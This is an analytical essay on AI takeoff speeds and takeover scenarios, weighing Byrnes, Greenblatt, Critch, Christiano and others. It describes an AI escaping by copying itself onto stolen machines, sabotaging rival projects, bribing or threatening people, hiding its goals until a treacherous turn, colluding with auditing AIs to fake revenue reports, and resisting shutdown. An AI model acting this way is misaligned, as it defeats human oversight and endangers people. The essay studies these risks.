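On the first day, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency. To attract users, it gives away software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build programs that run businesses by themselves. Five of these programs exist by day 30, and dozens by day 60. The programs buy computing power to improve their bargaining and start their own AI research. By day 90, many of them can predict how companies and governments will behave extremely reliably.

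Some of the programs then set up anonymous news sites, which leak true information about companies to make them more willing to do business. By day 150, the programs have deals with almost every major company. Over the next few months, one program buys up property companies and starts building free houses, eventually 100,000 a day. People are delighted, so governments are slow to object.

In the second year, three of the programs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes six hours to assemble and leads to five more a day until its materials run out. One program expands faster than the other two, but all three agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors rather than fight. The factories eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and everyone dies.

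The breakthrough is sudden and the rest takes little more than a year, yet no single system ever controls the world, because CoinMart gives its software away on the first day. Critch thought a single AI could certainly build such factories, but that several competing AIs might be more likely to, because competition rewards the fastest producer.

A breakthrough leads to several powerful systems only if it spreads faster than the systems improve. In the story, dozens of programs have the software by day 60, and they only become formidable around day 90. If the first one had become superintelligent within a week, it would have had no equals, as in the brain-in-a-box scenario.

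### Whether projects share their improvements

Hanson argued in 2008 that AI projects would trade and share improvements, as companies in other industries do. An isolated project would then compete against the combined work of everyone who shared. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could make much use of one another's knowledge. He pointed out that nobody building an AI at the time could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Hanson expected designs to become more alike, and thought AIs able to use other people's work would beat those that couldn't.

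Hanson's prediction about design has held up well. Most leading language models now use versions of one published design, the transformer, so a training trick that helps one company will often help another. But the company that makes a discovery also needs a reason to share it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that companies are more likely to keep an invention to themselves if they gain more from using it than from selling it. This could happen once AI does the research, because a better method would then help the company find the next one sooner. A lead would be most valuable at that point, and projects might share less as a result.

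### Secrecy, computing power and release

In the brain-in-a-box scenario, the breakthrough has to stay secret for at least as long as the takeoff lasts. A company can easily keep a secret for a week, but over a year some of the staff will probably leave, and investors and officials will ask what the company is doing. Fast progress makes secrecy easier mainly because the secret doesn't have to last as long.

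The AI must also run on a modest amount of hardware. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which the AI needs very little computing power. An AI that fills one of the world's largest data centres can't easily move, and its owners can cut off the electricity. One that needs only a few chips could copy itself onto rented or stolen machines all over the world.

But cheap hardware also helps rivals. If a small team can build a superintelligence on a few chips, so can anyone else who learns the method. An AI that needs a hundred billion dollars' worth of equipment would have few competitors, even if everybody knew how to build it. An AI that needs so little hardware that it can easily escape is also easy to reproduce, so the scenario depends heavily on nobody else finding or stealing the method in time.

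Whether an AI takes over also depends on its goals. If it does what its developers want, they hold the decisive advantage. Kokotajlo suggested that they might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over the world. They might also use the power for themselves, which would be a takeover by people rather than by the AI.

Finally, the AI has to get out. Its developers might release it because they expect to make money, or because they are losing a race and hope it will save them. Criminals or terrorists might also release it. Otherwise, it has to break out or persuade somebody to let it out. One bad decision is enough in the brain-in-a-box scenario because nobody gets a chance to correct it, whereas in a slower takeoff companies would have to keep making the same mistake for years, even after smaller accidents.

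### Taking over from almost nothing

An AI that already runs factories, banks and armies could take control without being much cleverer than people. A newly escaped AI controls none of these and must get everything it needs by persuasion, theft or invention.

Nobody knows how large an advantage this requires. One reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested an upper limit of half the world's economic output, since an AI that controlled more than that could probably win by ordinary military force. A lower limit is much harder to set, because some historical conquerors defeated large empires with fairly small technological advantages.

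Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence, so an AI might do something similar. But it took him years, and he started from a high position in the party. He also took over a working state, with people to run its farms, factories and railways, whereas an AI trying to replace humanity would have to manage without human workers.

An AI also needs electricity for its chips, and people maintain the power stations, repair the cables and deliver the spare parts. If it killed everyone next week, it would probably lose the power grid within days. To do without people, it would first need its own robots, mines and factories, or some technology that replaces them, such as the microscopic factories in Yudkowsky's version of the scenario. Developing these might take a year or more of physical experiments, because thinking faster doesn't speed up processes such as metal cooling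 or cells growing.

People who find the scenario plausible answer that the AI needs very little to survive. Suppose everyone died and left one AI as capable as John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it controls remotely. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for thirty years and chips for decades. Rebuilding a chip industry would take a long time, but the AI would have no competitors. It could also use simple, slow manufacturing methods that human companies avoid because they cost too much.

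This is a good reply to the claim that an AI couldn't survive without people, but it doesn't show that a takeover would be quick. The AI has to kill or disempower everyone first, and until then it depends on people who might notice what it is doing. It could hire, bribe, trick or threaten people to get their help, but they would work at human speed.

The time a takeover needs may therefore matter more than the length of the takeoff. Suppose an AI becomes superintelligent in a week and then needs a year to build up its physical power. A rival seven weeks behind would also become superintelligent, with more than ten months of that year left. The first AI could prevent this by breaking into the rival's computers and ruining its work. Sabotage wouldn't require factories or robots, so it might be the one part of the takeover that happens as quickly as the original story suggests.

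### How the conditions depend on one another

Some of these conditions make others more likely. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which diagrams arguments about AI as linked questions. An arrow from one question to another means that the answer to the first changes the likely answer to the second. Several arrows lead to the question of whether one or a few systems will be far more powerful than the rest.

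| Condition | Effect on the chance of a single leader | What affects the condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities jump around human level | Raises it, because one project presumably gets there first | How many breakthroughs are left, and how much unused hardware there is |
| Most of the cost comes before the AI works at all | Raises it, because few can afford to compete | The kind of AI |
| AIs can easily trade code and knowledge | Lowers it | The kind of AI |
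| More hardware brings large gains | Raises it, because the leader can spend its profits on chips | The kind of AI, and how hard it is to improve |
| Copying is easier than inventing | Lowers it | Fast progress may let the leader get away before others can copy it |
| Projects keep their discoveries secret | Raises it | Races between projects, and fast progress |
| The leader destroys or absorbs its rivals | Raises it | Races between projects, and whether people can correct the AI |

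The diagram has no direct arrow from the speed of takeoff to a single leader. Speed matters only through factors such as secrecy and copying, since a takeoff that speeds up every project equally gives none of them a better chance of pulling ahead. By contrast, the diagram assumes that a jump leaves one project leading "to begin with", though that lead may not last. In Critch's story, CoinMart is the only company with the new software on the first day, but other companies get it later.

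The project also allows for a route that needs neither a jump nor a fast takeoff. A government could gather most of the world's AI research into one enormous programme, as the United States did with nuclear research during the Second World War. One AI might then have no serious rivals because nobody else was allowed to build one or could afford to.

Because of these links, you can't calculate the chance of the scenario by multiplying the separate probabilities of its conditions. If a very fast takeoff and the leader keeping its method secret each had a 30 percent chance, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 9 percent. But if the chance of secrecy rose to 60 percent in a very fast takeoff, the chance of both would be 18 percent. Other links make the scenario less likely. For example, an AI that runs on cheap hardware is more likely to escape, but its developers are less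 likely to be the only people who can build one.

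## The case for a sudden jump from a new kind of AI

A new kind of AI that was cheap to train and took little work to perfect would make several of the conditions for a takeover by one system easier to meet. Byrnes expects someone to invent such an AI, probably in 5 to 25 years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent even if people did all the research.

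### The algorithm in the brain

Byrnes assumes that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent, however much data, training or extra software their developers add. He admits he could be wrong, but he doesn't argue the point in the post because he thinks everyone will find out fairly soon.

Byrnes does argue that something better is possible, and his evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, which starts out random and learns nearly everything from experience. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations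 based on them can only do trivial things. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

An AI with this core wouldn't need special preparation for each new job. Byrnes thinks a language model researcher who wanted an AI to run a restaurant would collect thousands of emails from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. Human restaurant owners need neither, because people can work out an unfamiliar job as they go along.

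The cortex proves that some algorithm can do what people do, but not that this algorithm is very different from the ones we have, or that it would need little compute to run on computer chips. One reader pointed to the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already revealed much about how the cortex works. The reader also noted that several rival designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that better algorithms may not be what is missing.

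### One gaming chip and thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. Training it would take about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10^22.

One gaming chip might need many months for that, but Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common type of AI chip. At their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, ten would take 23 days, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford that many chips, so governments couldn't control the technology by watching a few giant data centres.

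The estimate depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. One reader objected that the brain's advantage comes from its huge number of long-distance connections, and that a few chips couldn't move information quickly enough to match it, however fast they did arithmetic.

Byrnes also guesses that the new AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his reading, AI 2027 forecasts that the same progress will take millions of person-years with language models.

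He counts the 30 person-years from when the new AI does something that makes many people see it as a path to AGI, such as useful intellectual work that language models can't do. Until then, he expects it to have a few enthusiasts and niche uses, while almost everybody ignores it. The estimate leaves out earlier research, including the decades and billions of dollars already spent trying to understand the cortex.

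He expects the climb to take between zero and two years of calendar time. Zero is possible because a single training run might take the AI past both points in the same week. The resulting superintelligence could learn anything much faster than people can, though it wouldn't know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading and experimenting, and then understand the subject more deeply than any human expert.

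Byrnes doubts that anyone would sell or even use the AI before it became superintelligent. Costs would be so low that its developers wouldn't need revenue from customers to buy more chips, and any engineer working on a product could be making the AI much better instead. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world similar to today's, except with better chips and more language models.

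### Why the early work takes longest

Byrnes thinks the progress of language models, which makes thirty person-years seem far too low, is misleading here because these models learn mainly by imitation. A model trained on many examples of people writing a certain sentence in a certain situation learns to do the same. This quickly gives it many human abilities, but he thinks it won't easily get far beyond what people already know.

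A person who hears a puzzling sentence usually asks what it means rather than repeating it. Children can even create a language without having one to copy, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they developed a sign language complete with grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

Byrnes prefers to compare the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with random moves, and its developers had to do a lot of work before it could play as well as a skilled human. They then needed to do very little more to make it far better than any human, because it had never relied on copying human play. Byrnes expects the new AI to develop in the same way. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent, such as an inability to use language or to reason about new problems,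 would also stop it from doing impressive work, so he expects its developers to have solved the hard problems by the time people notice it.

This is also why Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, he expects recalcitrance to be low enough that ordinary human effort will produce very fast progress. AI might take over the research near the end and speed it up a little more. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has put too much emphasis on this stage, because by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will already be excellent at everything else, and the dangerous jump will have happened.

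### Why nobody has found it

If such a powerful method exists, someone should already have found it, given the huge rewards. Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely arrive much later than they could have, but gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and a baseball bat with its thickest part moved, which became popular in 2025.

Those inventions are poor precedents, because nobody was spending billions of dollars on luggage research. His comparison with mathematics better shows that a very valuable and fairly simple idea can take a long time to find. Anyone who proves the Riemann hypothesis will win a million dollars and lasting fame, but no one has managed it, and the proof might still turn out to be short. Similarly, statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

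Language models might also reach superintelligence before anyone finds the new method. In his post, Byrnes responds to this possibility only by assuming that language models will never reach superintelligence.

Language models might find the new method themselves, which would make the jump one more step in a smooth process of AI doing AI research. Byrnes expects them to help only as ordinary tools do, like search engines or programming software. He adds that he wouldn't much care if they did find it, because he wants to know what happens afterwards. That is reasonable if the only question is how dangerous the new AI would be. But if language models can make such a discovery, they will already be doing much of science, so the new AI will arrive in a world unlike today's.

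### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most detailed case for a slower takeoff. He thinks people will first build a worse version of the new AI, and that building it will take a lot of computing power. He expects somebody with a large data centre to train an AI that can automate much of AI research, and he expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

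Byrnes's own figures make this plausible. If the first version of the algorithm is a thousand times less efficient than the final one, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, the same as GPT-4, which large companies can easily afford. These companies could build useful AI with the new method while the small team in the basement was still trying to make it efficient.

Byrnes asked what could slow progress at this stage. For progress to be slow, at least one obstacle must take a long time to remove, even if others are easy to remove and new ones take their place. That obstacle must also let the AI do impressive things while preventing it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes couldn't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

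Greenblatt answered that researchers may need a long time to make the algorithm efficient, going from one that uses a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to one that uses the same amount. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, although developing them took years of research. Byrnes told a different commenter that he expects people to make brain-like algorithms run efficiently long before they can do anything useful, and that some are already working on this.

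Another commenter argued against Byrnes that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that help separately. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, build something like a weak AGI, and then need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one part by part, it may not run until you add the last part. Both could be right, because the order in which people discover the brain's improvements may differ from the order in which they evolved.

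They also disagreed over whether people could combine the new method with imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to train the new AI on huge amounts of human text, which would make it useful earlier and make its progress smoother. Byrnes imagined a woman, Alice, with an extra part in her brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation, and he thought this would hinder her learning. He added that an AI that still depended on imitation would probably be no better than a language model. His 30 person-years start only when the new AI does something that language models can't.

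This last reply preserves the estimate partly by moving its starting point. If the new method spends five years as a useful part of ordinary language models, the final climb could still be short, but the world would have had five years to study the method. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs were already fairly good, and that AlphaGo's developers had plenty of computing power. Applied to AI in general, the comparison suggests a very different scenario from a brain in a basement, because language models would do a large share of human work before a well-funded project overtook them.

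### How steep the climb would have to be

Greenblatt also tried to measure how much better AI gets when its developers have ten times as much effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He measured the improvement in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary. In a profession with two million members, someone one standard deviation above the middle ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

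Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by a little over one standard deviation, with "huge error bars". On exams that people also take, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, and had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Greenblatt gets higher estimates from some other comparisons, including 2 to 4 standard deviations from AlphaGo Zero's progress at Go and 2 to 6 from the relationship between brain size and IQ in people.

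AlphaZero therefore needed less extra computing power than a language model might, but still a considerable amount. In his comment, Greenblatt guessed that it takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power to climb the 5.5 standard deviations from a skilled Go player (2 above the middle) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above).

The table applies the same climb to AI in general. Greenblatt thinks effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. His middle estimate is that it would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

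| Gain from each tenfold increase | Increase needed for the climb | Time at fifteenfold a year | Time at a millionfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 40,000 times | 3.9 years | 9 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 70 times | 19 months | 4 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 13 times | 11 months | 10 weeks |

Greenblatt can easily imagine the gain from each tenfold increase rising to between 4 and 6 standard deviations, which would take AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. Even if AI did all the research, crossing that range in two weeks would require a gain of about 24 standard deviations per tenfold increase, twenty times his estimate for language models.

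Byrnes would answer that curves measured on language models are no evidence about a different learning algorithm. In his scenario, a sudden jump could also come from adding chips. If ten chips are enough to train a skilled AI, its developers could rent 10,000 for the next run, a thousandfold increase without any new ideas. If each tenfold increase improves the AI by 1.2 standard deviations, it would go from skilled to slightly better than the best human, and at 3 standard deviations it would be far beyond any human. But if the first version already fills a large data centre, as Greenblatt expects, there won't be many spare chips to add.

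Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He was more open to smaller jumps, and gave a 10 percent chance that AI will gain at least two years of progress at once before it can fully automate AI research. He thought people working on AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

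Greenblatt also saw the current level of investment in AI as modest evidence against the scenario. People who expect smooth progress predicted huge investment in weaker AI, while the brain-in-a-box view was compatible with high or low investment. He thought this should roughly halve the odds of Byrnes's view relative to the smoother one, which matters little to anyone already very confident.

### How language models became more efficient

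During this exchange Byrnes asked what the improvements in language models' algorithms consisted of. If thousands of small discoveries had made the models steadily more efficient, the new kind of AI might need a similarly long series, but it might mature quickly if most of the gains had come from a few big ideas.

He published his answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and added a note about it to his original post in July 2026. His answer relies heavily on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

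Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as models get bigger. Suppose the transformer is twice as efficient as older designs in a small model and 20 times as efficient in a large one. If developers switch to it and then just build bigger models, the usual method of measurement will show another tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithms haven't changed. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says that such innovations account for most of the past decade's gains in the main stage of training.

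Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and a correction to the balance between model size and data, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He roughly divides this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from adjustments to the software and hardware, and 8 from better training data.

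His July note says that the long series of improvements is partly an illusion, and that the real part depends on language models needing huge amounts of data and computing power. A brain-like AI would need much less of both, and its developers could test new ideas quickly because training runs would be cheap.

Byrnes's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He says that he has no experience training language models, that he wrote the post quickly, and that comparisons like this aren't strong evidence either way. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability falls. The 60× in the title is the highest of these figures, and the author expects about a 20-fold gain over the next year, with a likely range of 2 to 200. This doesn't refute Byrnes if most of the gain comes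 from better data, but it shows how little people agree on the basic numbers.

The MIT findings may also count against Byrnes, whose argument requires the next major method to work extremely well on a few chips. If the transformer's advantage was smallest in small models, then the most important new method of the past decade favored people with large computers.

### What language models have done since

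The premise that language models will never become superintelligent is the easiest part of Byrnes's argument to check. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. One reader called this an insane standard because very few people could pass it. Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example rather than a definition, to show people impressed by exam scores how much AI still couldn't do.

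Language models haven't come close to passing. Anthropic found no area of its AI research in which Claude was fully autonomous, and none of the models Epoch AI tried on its staff's work met its standard for an employee. Those tasks are far smaller than building a company.

But the gap has narrowed since Byrnes wrote. Within weeks of his post, language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. By August 2026, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research. Byrnes predicted that language models would remain everyday aids for researchers, like search engines. An AI that can complete most of a research task from a general instruction is more than that, so this prediction looks worse than it did in 2025. The claim that language models can't reach superintelligence could still be true.

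Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that models still get most of their ability from imitation, despite newer training methods. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task and gets a reward if it succeeds. As one reader summarised the essay, imitation teaches a model something with every word, while RL needs far more text to teach anything new. For example, a model that copies a 1,000-word proof gets 1,000 small corrections, but one that writes its own proof may learn only whether it passed. RL may therefore mainly teach models when to use methods they have already picked up from people.

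Even if this is right, language models might still automate AI research, since much of it consists of using known methods well. In 2025, Greenblatt roughly estimated a 65 percent chance that language models will be the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035. He put the chance that people would reach superintelligence just by scaling them up at only about 30 percent. One commenter suggested 2030 to 2032 as a deadline for language models to automate AI research. By then the growth in computing power should be slowing and easily available data running out, so missing the deadline would be a strong sign that a new kind of AI is necessary.

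If language models do automate it first, the new algorithm Byrnes expects could still produce a jump later. Byrnes thinks that even five years of widely used, mediocre AGI wouldn't protect anyone, because a much more capable AI could outbid or overpower all the weaker ones. That argument supports his fear of a takeover, but by then the world would no longer be unprepared in the way his scenario describes.

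### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They confidently predict what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with today's methods, but say it is much harder to predict when or how that will come about. They think AI could speed up its own improvement, but they don't commit to a takeoff of any particular length.

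*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs end up with goals nobody chose because developers grow them through training rather than designing them piece by piece. It also argues that an AI far more capable than humanity would succeed in pursuing those goals, and that people wouldn't survive. The argument doesn't require a jump, a gaming chip or a new kind of AI. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable belongs to a large company and runs on an enormous number of chips. It escapes and gains power with human help before it becomes superintelligent.

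A jump matters more to their claim that people will get only one real attempt. Engineers can practise on AIs that are too weak to take over, but their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. This is true even if progress is smooth, but if each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers will have practised on a very similar one, and their methods are more likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think this wouldn't be enough, and compare the task to launching a space probe, which can fail despite careful testing because nobody can repair it after launch. Their case for danger can hold without a jump, but their near-certainty is harder to justify if progress comes in small steps.

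## What becomes of the danger if there is no jump

Anyone who stops expecting a jump in AI's abilities also has to stop expecting one system to take over an unprepared world. They may still have good reason to worry about AI, but not quite the same reason. Between 2018 and 2020, several supporters of AI safety research noticed that the field had changed its argument but kept its conclusion, and asked how suspicious this should make everyone.

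### A new argument for an old conclusion

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel described the disaster story that most published arguments shared. A single system makes a massive jump in ability, somebody gives it a simple goal such as making paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. Garfinkel saw little reason to expect such jumps. The order of events also seemed backwards to him, because developers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable as they train it.

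He also warned of "justification drift", in which people stay just as interested in AI while their reasons change. He called this a "potential check engine light", since they may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Similarly, someone who wants a new car might say that the old one is unsafe and then, when a mechanic finds nothing wrong with it, that it uses too much petrol. The second reason may be true, but it is worth checking.

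Garfinkel still ranked AI safety far above most other ways to improve the long-term future, partly because so few people were working on it. According to 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers organisation that interviewed him, he wanted the field to keep growing but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the charge more bluntly in a January 2020 interview, also with 80,000 Hours. "It feels kind of strange that there's been this shift in arguments," he said, and added that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". Christiano, for example, expected many slightly misaligned AIs to gain power gradually, which MacAskill thought was much like existing problems with capitalism. MacAskill said this might be a great argument, but he wanted more support for such a big claim than a couple of blog posts by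 one person. He also admitted that he didn't know how many people believed each version.

MacAskill had recently cut his estimate of existential risk this century from 20 percent to 1 percent. (An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.) He had previously adopted the estimate of Toby Ord, whom he greatly respects, and had now tried to work out his own, so the drop didn't only reflect changes in the arguments.

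Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that a jump supports three separate steps of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It explains how one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and why people couldn't learn to control AI by trial and error. It also makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI that has been hiding its goals attacks. If AI improves gradually, some weaker AI will presumably try to deceive people and get caught, or fail to hide its goals at all.

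Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally much less detailed. Some were about dangers other than misaligned AI. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might wear away things people value. He thought these dangers could arise without a jump but would rarely be existential in scale.

A researcher can take up a new argument, such as one about a problem missing from *Superintelligence*, without admitting that the book was wrong. One reader of Adamczewski's paper pointed out that many people who worry about a jump have always thought it unlikely. If someone lowers their estimate of the chance of a jump from 30 percent to 10 percent, preparing for it may still be the best use of their time.

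The charge was a fair description of what people had published by 2019. A book had argued for the old conclusion, while the new arguments for it were scattered across a few blogs. But this shows only that the newer arguments needed more work.

### What Martin thought had survived

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Sammy Martin replied to MacAskill that he thought people had become less confident that AI progress would jump but had kept their other claims. In an interview that Martin quotes, Christiano described rough agreement among safety researchers that progress would probably have exploded by the time AI reached human level. They mainly disagreed about what would happen before then.

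In Martin's thought experiment, somebody drops an already superhuman AI into a world with no other AI. Both camps would expect it to improve itself rapidly, but Christiano doesn't expect the first superhuman AI to arrive in such a world.

This is a good answer to the claim that everything has changed. MacAskill has since moved toward Martin's view, telling 80,000 Hours in an interview that he now took the idea of an intelligence explosion much more seriously. But Martin's answer supports the speed of the old scenario better than its danger. Very fast progress can give one project a decisive advantage, as the calculations from Martin's equation showed, but it doesn't explain why people would have learned nothing from the weaker AIs that came before.

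Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised both essays for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with Martin that the debate is mostly about the path to powerful AI. He still thought the path was important and had many consequences.

One of those consequences is that a different gap in ability becomes dangerous. A single AI must be far ahead of the next-best AI to defeat everyone, but people can gradually lose control if AIs in general are far ahead of people. Suppose ten equally capable AIs run most of the world's companies and armies, and each is a hundred times as capable as any person. None can overpower the other nine, but if all of them have goals that people dislike, people will have little say in what happens.

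Shah noticed the obvious objection that people could correct the AIs' goals while the AIs were still weak. He wasn't satisfied with it, because the fault might be easy to see but hard to fix, and a weak AI with slightly wrong goals might be so useful that people would keep it anyway. He expected humanity to deal with the problem, but mainly out of a general faith that people would cope, and he wanted a specific account of how.

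### Takeovers without a jump

Clarke and Martin's 2021 comparison of seven takeover stories includes five in which AI's abilities never jump. They define a takeover as any outcome in which AIs with goals that are bad by human standards make the most important decisions about the future, even if nobody loses a battle.

In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, companies and governments gradually hand over work such as policing, manufacturing and management to AIs trained on things people can measure. An AI that police use to reduce reported crime, for example, might discourage people from reporting crimes because that is easier than preventing them. As the AIs become more capable, the measured results keep improving while people understand and control less and less of what is happening. The takeover doesn't happen on any particular day. Clarke and Martin thought there might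 be an even chance that the AIs would leave some people alive, though mostly powerless.

Christiano wrote another story in which people notice the problem and keep trying to fix it. They train AIs to make the world look good to human judges. In one incident, the AI running a factory colludes with the AIs auditing it to report an excellent quarter with revenue that doesn't exist. People install better monitoring and punish collusion, and things seem fine for a while. But eventually the AIs become so capable that the easiest way to make everything look good is to seize the cameras and sensors and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

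Critch's *Production Web* is a slower version of his flash economy. Companies train AIs to produce as much as possible, without trying to make them care what people think of the results. Both stories end when the AIs have used up what people need to survive.

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, training gives the AIs goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding being shut down. They obey while they are weak, because disobedient AIs get shut down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a big cyberattack causes some of them to fail, which sets off other failures. When the crisis is over, people can no longer get rid of the AIs.

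The table summarises what each scenario requires. It is based on Clarke and Martin's comparison and a second essay that Martin wrote with Clarke's help.

| Story | Speed | Number of AIs | Pressure to keep using AI | Ability needed for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Hardly matters after release | Extreme, because the AI starts with almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump, then months | Several | Strong | High, but the AIs build their own factories first |
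| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Strong | Almost none, because people hand over control |
| Christiano's story of repeated fixes | Gradual | Many | Fairly strong | Enough to seize sensors by force, with factories and drones already under AI control |
| *Production Web* | Gradual | Many | Very strong | Slightly less, because the AIs don't need to keep up appearances |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Strong enough to survive a series of disasters | Less again, because the AIs act during a crisis |
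| Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | Gradual, but much faster than today | One | A race for military or economic power | Very high, because the AI must beat other advanced AIs |

These are best guesses about other people's stories, and the two essays sometimes differ. The earlier essay says that Christiano's story of repeated fixes probably needs somewhat more competitive pressure than *What failure looks like*, part 1, or somewhat faster progress, because there are more accidents for people to ignore. The later essay says it needs less pressure, because people make more effort to correct the AIs. Both readings are reasonable because the stories specify their politics and economics only loosely.

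### What has to replace speed

One bad decision can be enough for a brain in a box to take over, because it acts too fast for people to respond. In the gradual stories people have years to respond. Martin's main finding is that anyone telling such a story therefore has to explain why the response is so ineffective that many companies and governments keep using dangerous AI for so long.

The response has to fail repeatedly. Suppose a catastrophe requires five mistakes and each has a 70 percent chance. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that people make all five is about 17 percent. But they are probably related. A government that ignores the first accident because it fears falling behind a rival has the same reason to ignore the second. Competitive pressure matters so much in these stories because it can cause many of the mistakes.

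Martin compared AI with nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where doing so would have brought a temporary advantage. But countries kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s, because fuel was extremely useful and the harm was slow and fell largely on others.

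AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if people had already seen a smaller version of the disaster, they were sure beforehand that using the AI would be catastrophic, and the harm followed quickly. The second part of *What failure looks like* comes closest to this, because its AIs are openly harmful before the end. Only exceptional pressure would explain why people in that story carry on. The first part is more like climate change, because each step brings someone a profit and the loss of control is gradual and easy to argue about. It therefore requires less foolishness than the other gradual stories, although its ending may also be less terrible.

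In the comments on the 2021 comparison, Martin said he had taken Joseph Carlsmith's report on AIs that seek power to assume that takeoff wouldn't be extremely fast. Carlsmith replied that he meant it to cover both fast and slow takeoffs, but had written some of it specifically to answer people who think we are safe as long as nothing like a brain in a box happens. That was why he spent so much time on decisions to release AI, early accidents and how people might correct their mistakes.

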